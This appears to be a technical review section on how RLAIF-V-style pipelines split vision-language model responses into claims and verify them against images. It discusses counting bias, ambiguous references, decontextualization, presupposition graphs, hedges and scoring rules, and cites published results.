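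Asking "how many?" instead of a yes/no question does little to stop models from giving familiar numbers. Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about the altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models wrongly answered "yes" in 74.9% of cases and gave the familiar answer to an open question in 75.7%. A false claim that an altered animal has four legs would therefore pass about as often with either kind of question.

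#### Marking objects before counting them

A verifier could also list or mark the objects before it gives a number. When Jia and colleagues had Qwen3-VL 32B put numbered tags on the objects, its accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. Listing coordinates instead gave 81.1%. But the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell with both methods, to 57.8% with tags and 53.3% with a list. Across dot drawings and crowded photographs, it left 46.6 of every 100 objects untagged and placed 45.3 tags where there was no object. *GeoScope* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that listing, pointing and reasoning do not consistently improve counting without training.

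A verifier that can point accurately could use marks to check whether a response has described one cup twice. It would mark the cup on the left, the cup by the plate and the cup near the window, then look for two marks in the same place. Models trained to count are a natural choice for this. Two of them, Molmo 72B and Moondream 2B, averaged 36.02% on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, about twice the average of the five leading models.

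#### Testing neighbouring numbers

The pipeline can ask about three, four and five bicycles and compare how strongly the verifier answers "yes" to each, instead of asking it for a number. A bias that raises all three equally cancels out, as it does when a claim is compared with its opposite. If the verifier reads "four" as "at least four", the pipeline should accept "four" only when the answer is "yes" for four and "no" for five. Either way, checking each number takes more than one call.

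Part of the case for this comes from CLIP, the image-text similarity model. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) trained it to score a correct caption above a copy with a different number. *CountCLIP* (2024), which reproduces that work, tests the model by scoring a caption with each of nine possible numbers and picking the best match. More indirect evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who trained a small model to count up to 49 stones in pictures. It never named the right number for 50 to 99 stones, but it judged whether a picture had as many stones as a text had characters with over 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A model comparing quantities can therefore use information that is lost when it has to name a number. It is less clear whether this holds for large models and ordinary photographs, and the comparison would still fail if the verifier were strongly biased toward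 the familiar number.

#### One claim for the total

These questions help only if the splitter keeps the number, so it should write exactly one count claim for each group of objects. The other claims can leave the number out, for example by saying "the bicycles", so that a miscount lowers the score by only one point. For the cups, the claim would be "There are at least three cups", because the response may describe three and leave out a fourth. If the response also says "three cups in all", the claim should say "exactly three".

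*PDA* (2026), a method for protecting models against manipulated images, similarly extracts the number of main subjects from a caption as a separate claim, then writes questions that test it against the image. The claim records only whether there is one subject, two or many, so three bicycles and four would both be recorded as "many". For ranking image descriptions, the claim needs the actual number and a description of the group, as in "Exactly four bicycles lean on the wall." The pipeline can then ask how many bicycles lean on the wall, and give the answer less weight when the number is too high for the verifier to count reliably.

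## Claims whose truth depends on context

A verifier can check "Exactly four bicycles lean on the wall" because the claim states both the number and the group it describes. Many other claims depend on something they leave out:

| The claim depends on | Example | Why the claim alone isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which object it refers to | "The man wears a hat." | The picture shows two men, and only one has a hat. |
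| Another claim | "The motorcycle is blue." | There is no motorcycle. |
| The user's question | "The one on the left." | The user asked which umbrella was open. |
| How sure the response was | "The animal is possibly a dog." | It is a fox, but at that distance it could be a dog. |
| Outside knowledge | "This is the Charles Bridge." | The picture shows a bridge but not its name. |
| The task | "Tom is waiting for his sister." | The user asked for a story about the picture. |

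RLAIF-V has trouble with these claims because it divides the information between two models. The splitter gets the user's question and the response, but not the image. The verifier gets only the image and one yes/no question, so context from the user's question or the response reaches it only if the splitter writes that context into the claim.

Often the splitter has no reason to specify which person a claim refers to. If a response mentions only one man, "the man" is clear in the text, and the splitter has no information that the photograph shows two. The verifier can detect both men in the image but can't determine which one the response meant.

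When an image shows two men and only one wears a hat, a verifier asked "Does the man wear a hat?" can err in either direction. If it looks for any man in a hat, it will accept the claim even if the response was about the bareheaded man. If it checks only the most prominent man, it may reject a true claim about the other.

Even with the user's question, the splitter can drop context that a claim needs. If the user asks "What is the man on the left wearing?" and the model answers "A hat", the splitter may write "The man is wearing a hat", which looks self-contained but omits which man is meant. Hypothetical questions are riskier. A model asked who would get wet if it rained might sensibly answer "The man in the grey coat." If the splitter turns this into "The man in the grey coat is wet", the claim is false even though the answer was good.

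### How often a reference is ambiguous

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, showed how easily automatically written questions become ambiguous. They generated 600 questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-made scenes containing simple coloured shapes. Every scene comes with a complete list of its objects, their properties and their positions, so a program could fill in question templates and work out the answers. The program also had a check meant to reject ambiguous questions. When the researchers later audited the questions against the same lists, they still had to remove 138:

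| Question type | Generated | No unique referent | Several correct answers | Answer contradicts the scene | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 150 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| Counts | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Existence | 150 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 129 |
| Relations | 150 | 70 | 24 | 0 | 56 |

Almost two thirds of the relation questions failed. A question about what is behind "the metal cube" works only if there is exactly one metal cube, while "How many metal cubes are there?" works with any number. The failure rate won't apply to photographs, since CLEVR scenes are full of similar objects. But the program had a full description of each scene, whereas RLAIF-V's splitter has only the text.

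Ambiguity is common with real photographs too. Wang and colleagues also used VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, with questions about them. For 3,694 of 19,176 picture-question pairs (19%), all five annotators agreed that the question was ambiguous or that the picture did not contain the answer.

Current models can flag an ambiguous reference if the answer format allows it. Wang and colleagues edited clear CLEVR questions so that several objects fitted the description. For example, they deleted "yellow" from a question about the shape of a yellow metal object, so that the question could refer to either a cube or a sphere. On attribute questions edited this way, 79% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers mentioned several objects, compared with 3% on the original questions. RLAIF-V uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so its verifier cannot flag an ambiguous reference.

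### True claims that form a false description

Ambiguous references can let a false text pass every check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studied this in biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A language model can mix the two lives into one biography. Each sentence is true of one of the men, so a checker that verifies each sentence separately can mark them all as true, even though the biography as a whole is true of neither.

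In descriptions of photographs, "the man" and "he" can cause the same confusion as a shared name. Suppose a response to the invented photograph says, "The man wears a grey coat. He holds a black umbrella. He stands on the right."

| Claim | Man on the left | Man on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The man wears a grey coat. | False | True |
| The man holds a black umbrella. | True | False |
| The man stands on the right. | False | True |
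| False claims in total | 2 | 1 |

Every claim is true of somebody, so a verifier that accepts any match gives the response a perfect score. A fairer method would assume that all three claims are about the same man and choose the one who fits best:

rejections = the smallest number, over all candidates *c*, of claims that are false of *c*

The response would then lose one point, for the umbrella. Checking three claims against two candidates takes six verifier calls instead of three, and the pipeline needs a way to direct the verifier to each man in turn.

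Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. "The street is wet because a hydrant has burst" may become "The street is wet" and "A hydrant has burst". Both could be true even if the street is wet from rain.

### Adding the missing context

Researchers who check written text often rewrite each claim so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text, a step called decontextualization. "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was a director". Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, point out that a name may not be enough to identify a person. In their example, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim says only "Ann Jansson", a document about someone else with that name can appear to support it.

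They propose two criteria for a good rewrite. It should mean what the original claim meant in context, and it should add as little as possible. To make the second criterion precise, they choose the rewrite *m* that the largest number of documents would fully support:

*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)|

*E*(*m*) is the set of documents that support every part of *m*. "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" ranks above a version that adds Jansson's date of birth and club, because fewer documents support the added details.

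A photograph is only one piece of evidence, so this count can't be used to choose between descriptions. The nearest equivalent is to prefer details that a verifier can confirm reliably, such as "the man in the grey coat" over "the man who looks impatient".

Gunjal and Durrett tested several rewriting methods on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A judgment counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, relied on a document about the right person. The last two columns come from a separate human review of 25 claims.

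| Form of the claim | Average words | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original atomic claim | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Rewritten with a more cautious prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Ambiguity identified first, then rewritten | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

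Every kind of rewriting helped, but even in the best case the checker accepted about 61% of the unsupported claims. The cautious prompt added nothing unnecessary but left most claims ambiguous, while the simple prompt often added unnecessary information.

Added details can also make a true claim fail verification. In another experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a claim but not a detail that rewriting had added to it. After reviewing the results by hand, they estimated that unnecessary details could cause this problem for 1.7% of all claims with the cautious prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. If image claims failed independently and at the same rates, about 18% of answers with 11.3 claims, FaithScore's average, would contain at least one such failure with the cautious prompt, and 68% would with the simple one.

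The added material may also be wrong. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim "He began his wrestling career" was true, but a language model expanded it to "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career". The checker rejected the expanded claim because the added name belongs to a different wrestler.

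A rejection count depends on how often the splitter repeats such a mistake. If a response calls the grey coat blue and the splitter then writes "the man in the blue coat" in four other claims, that one wrong colour can add five rejections to the count.

Wanner and colleagues' solution is to give the checker both versions, the short claim to judge and the long one only as context. With this method, it accepted the claim about the wrestler. They tried three forms of the same claims on biographies by 12 language models:

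- The checker accepted 35.9% of the short claims.
- It accepted 47.7% of the rewritten claims.
- It accepted 51.6% of the short claims when it also had the rewritten ones as context.

Adding the context changed 16.5% of the verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Wanner and colleagues did not compare the new verdicts with human labels, so these figures don't show whether accuracy improved. Many of the changes are probably right, since a checker can't confirm a claim about an unidentified "he". A verifier looking at a photograph may instead accept such a claim too easily, because it can match "he" to any man in the picture. If so, good context should make it reject more claims, and a similar rise in acceptance would be a warning sign.

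Some sentences are ambiguous even when read with the whole text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, which labels such sentences "Cannot be disambiguated". RLAIF-V's splitter has no such label, so it has to pick one meaning without enough evidence or leave the claim vague.

### Claims that presuppose other claims

"The motorcycle is blue" presupposes that there is a motorcycle. If there isn't one, Bertrand Russell's theory implies that the claim is false, while P. F. Strawson argued that it is neither true nor false. For claim checking, the answer should be "no", because the image doesn't support the claim. But *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models often denied that there was a motorcycle and then agreed that it was blue.

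Their method, which evaluates text-to-image models, sets four requirements for the questions. Like the claims in a good split, the questions must be atomic, cover the whole prompt without inventing anything, and not duplicate each other. The fourth requirement is valid dependencies, which means the method skips a question when an earlier answer has made it meaningless.

A language model lists the entities, attributes, relations and overall features, such as style, in the prompt. It then writes a yes/no question for each and records which questions depend on which. These dependencies form a directed graph without loops. For example, "Is there a motorcycle?" is a parent of "Is the motorcycle blue?" If the answer to the parent is "no", the child and every question below it are skipped. Human experts judged all the dependencies valid for 30 prompts, and an automatic check of 160 prompts found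 99% of them valid.

Cho and colleagues also measured how often three models of that period gave the same answers as people:

| Question type | mPLUG-large | InstructBLIP | PaLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 81.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Relations | 74.7% | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| Attributes | 61.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| Overall features | 45.6% | 48.3% | 47.2% |
| All questions | 72.1% | 70.4% | 73.8% |

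Agreement varied widely around the average for attributes. PaLI agreed with people on 83.6% of questions about colour, 67.4% about counts, 53.9% about shape, 21.1% about style and 13.7% about written text. Part of the disagreement came from the questions themselves. People also disagreed with each other about whether a picture was "highly detailed", and many didn't know enough to recognise a Studio Ghibli style. A dependency graph doesn't help with these questions, because their difficulty doesn't come from a missing parent.

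#### Scoring the skipped claims

A pipeline that ranks responses still needs a rule for scoring skipped claims. If it ignores them, a response loses one point for an invented motorcycle, however much it says about the motorcycle. The pipeline can instead count every skipped claim as an error. *FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark that asks vision-language models about objects and their details. If a model gets the question about an object's existence wrong, the benchmark also counts all the questions that depend on it as wrong.

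Whether a pipeline ignores skipped claims or counts them as errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response invents a motorcycle and adds three details about it, while another makes two unrelated mistakes. With a perfect verifier, the first response scores −1 if the pipeline ignores the three details and −4 if it counts them as errors. The second scores −2 either way.

Real verifiers also make mistakes about the parent claim. The table below shows the expected number of rejected claims for a verifier that rejects 84% of invented objects, 60% of false details and 10% of true claims, assuming its verdicts are independent. Each response mentions a motorcycle and gives three details about it.

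| What the response says | Check every claim | Ignore skipped claims | Count skipped claims as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented motorcycle, three invented details | 2.64 | 1.13 | 3.65 |
| Real motorcycle, one wrong detail | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Real motorcycle, all details right | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

If skipped claims are ignored, a response is barely penalized for elaborating on an invented object. Each further detail about the invented motorcycle adds only 0.10 points to the penalty on average, about the same as a true detail about a real one (0.09). Counting skipped claims as errors prevents this, but increases the penalty when the verifier wrongly answers "no" about a real object. If it misses a real motorcycle, the response loses four points for four true claims.

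The second rule fits the definition of hallucination better, since the image supports none of the invented details. A reasonable compromise would be to count skipped claims as errors only when the verifier is confident about the parent claim, and to check them separately otherwise.

This protection may matter less for newer models. Wang and colleagues asked some of them about objects that were not in the scene. The share of answers that denied the premise or declined to answer was higher than for ordinary questions, by 94 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59 for Gemma 4 12B. Most of these questions were open-ended, which left the models free to reject the premise, so yes/no questions could give different results.

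### Hedges, outside knowledge and stories

If the splitter keeps the hedge in "The animal is possibly a dog", the verifier gets the question "Is the animal possibly a dog?" and could answer "yes" for many animals that aren't dogs. If the splitter removes the hedge, as *IntroConformal*'s prompt requires, a hedged mistake is penalized as much as a confident one. RLAIF-V's prompt has no rule for hedges, so the splitter may keep one and remove another in the same response. A pipeline could remove the hedge but deduct only half a point if the claim is wrong. This would reward the model for expressing doubt, and a limit like *ClaimDiff-RL*'s could stop it from hedging everything.

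Claims that need outside knowledge come up in RLAIF-V's own training data. Yu and colleagues took some of their prompts from a dataset of landmarks, a dataset of films and OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. A response about a picture of Prague might contain three quite different claims:

- "Statues line the bridge" is visible in the picture.
- "This is the Charles Bridge" requires the verifier to recognise it.
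- "Construction began in 1357" isn't something a photograph can show.

A verifier that can't recognize the bridge can only guess at the second claim, and a bias toward answering yes would make it accept wrong names as readily as right ones. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* forbids outside knowledge, so the verifier should reject the second and third claims even when they are true. Training on its verdicts could teach a model to stop naming landmarks. It would make more sense to use a verifier that can recognize many landmarks for the second claim and to check the third against a written source, as *FActScore* does.

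Stories are the clearest case where a low score doesn't mean a bad response. If a user asks for a story about the two men by the wall, the response may name them, give them a sister and explain why they are waiting. RLAIF-V's splitter prompt excludes opinions but not fiction, so every invented fact could become a rejected claim, and the ranking would then favor stories that invent less.

Yu and colleagues allowed for this in RefoMB, a benchmark they built to evaluate the trained models. GPT-4 compares two responses using a detailed written description of the picture, and its instructions allow stories to add details missing from the description. Training with RLAIF-V didn't seem to harm creative writing on this benchmark. On 33 creative tasks, the smaller model's win rate against GPT-4V rose from 6.1% to 12.1%, and the larger model's from 6.1% to 18.7%. But the training prompts came mainly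 from image descriptions and question answering, so the results don't show what would happen if the pipeline scored stories directly.

### Which remedies suit image claims

Giving the verifier the whole response would resolve many pronouns and show whether a sentence belongs to a story. Wanner and colleagues tested adding less context, either one sentence or one rewritten claim, when verifying text. For images, Vethiappan and colleagues found a small advantage in judging facts together, which also supports giving more context, but only for short statements. With a long description, the earlier text could make the verifier more likely to confirm an invented object that fits the scene. Asking about each claim separately helps to avoid this. Adding only the user's question and the sentence that contains the claim would supply most of the missing context with less of this risk.

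**Pointing to a region** removes the ambiguity of "the man" if the pipeline points to the right man. An object detector can draw a box around each man, but it can't determine which one the response refers to. The pipeline could try each man and keep the best fit, as in the example with the grey coat and the umbrella. Patil and colleagues tested boxes on relations and Jia and colleagues tested numbered tags on counts, but neither tested the choice between two possible referents. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 dataset for that problem, VQ-FocusAmbiguity, which labels the parts of a picture that an ambiguous question could refer to.

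**A "cannot tell" verdict** would keep the verifier from guessing, but models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On VizWiz photographs of poor quality, Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the questions and InternVL3.5 8B only 8%. Refusal rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Wang and colleagues asked four models for short answers, their refusal rates on such photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. A strict yes/no format may lower them further.

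A pipeline could instead measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. Wang and colleagues tested whether this separates clear VizWiz questions from those that the picture doesn't settle, most of which were ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the best such measure ranked an unsettled question as more uncertain than a clear one 78% of the time (chance is 50%). But answer length alone achieved 73%, and after they controlled for length, the best measure achieved only 67%. Length can't help when the answer is a one-word verdict, so 67% is probably the better guide for verdicts.

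The score should also depend on why the verifier can't tell, which a single "cannot tell" label doesn't record. If the question is unclear, the splitter may have caused the problem, and the response shouldn't lose a point. If the question is clear but the picture doesn't show the answer, the response has made an unsupported claim and should lose a point.

**Dropping uncheckable claims** is the easiest remedy, but it leaves those claims unpenalized, and the results from *BalCapRL* suggest that a model may then learn to make more of them. Dropping is safer when the user's request makes the claims uncheckable, because both responses in a pair answer the same request. When the prompt asks for a story, the pipeline can leave it out of the training set, so that neither response gets a score.
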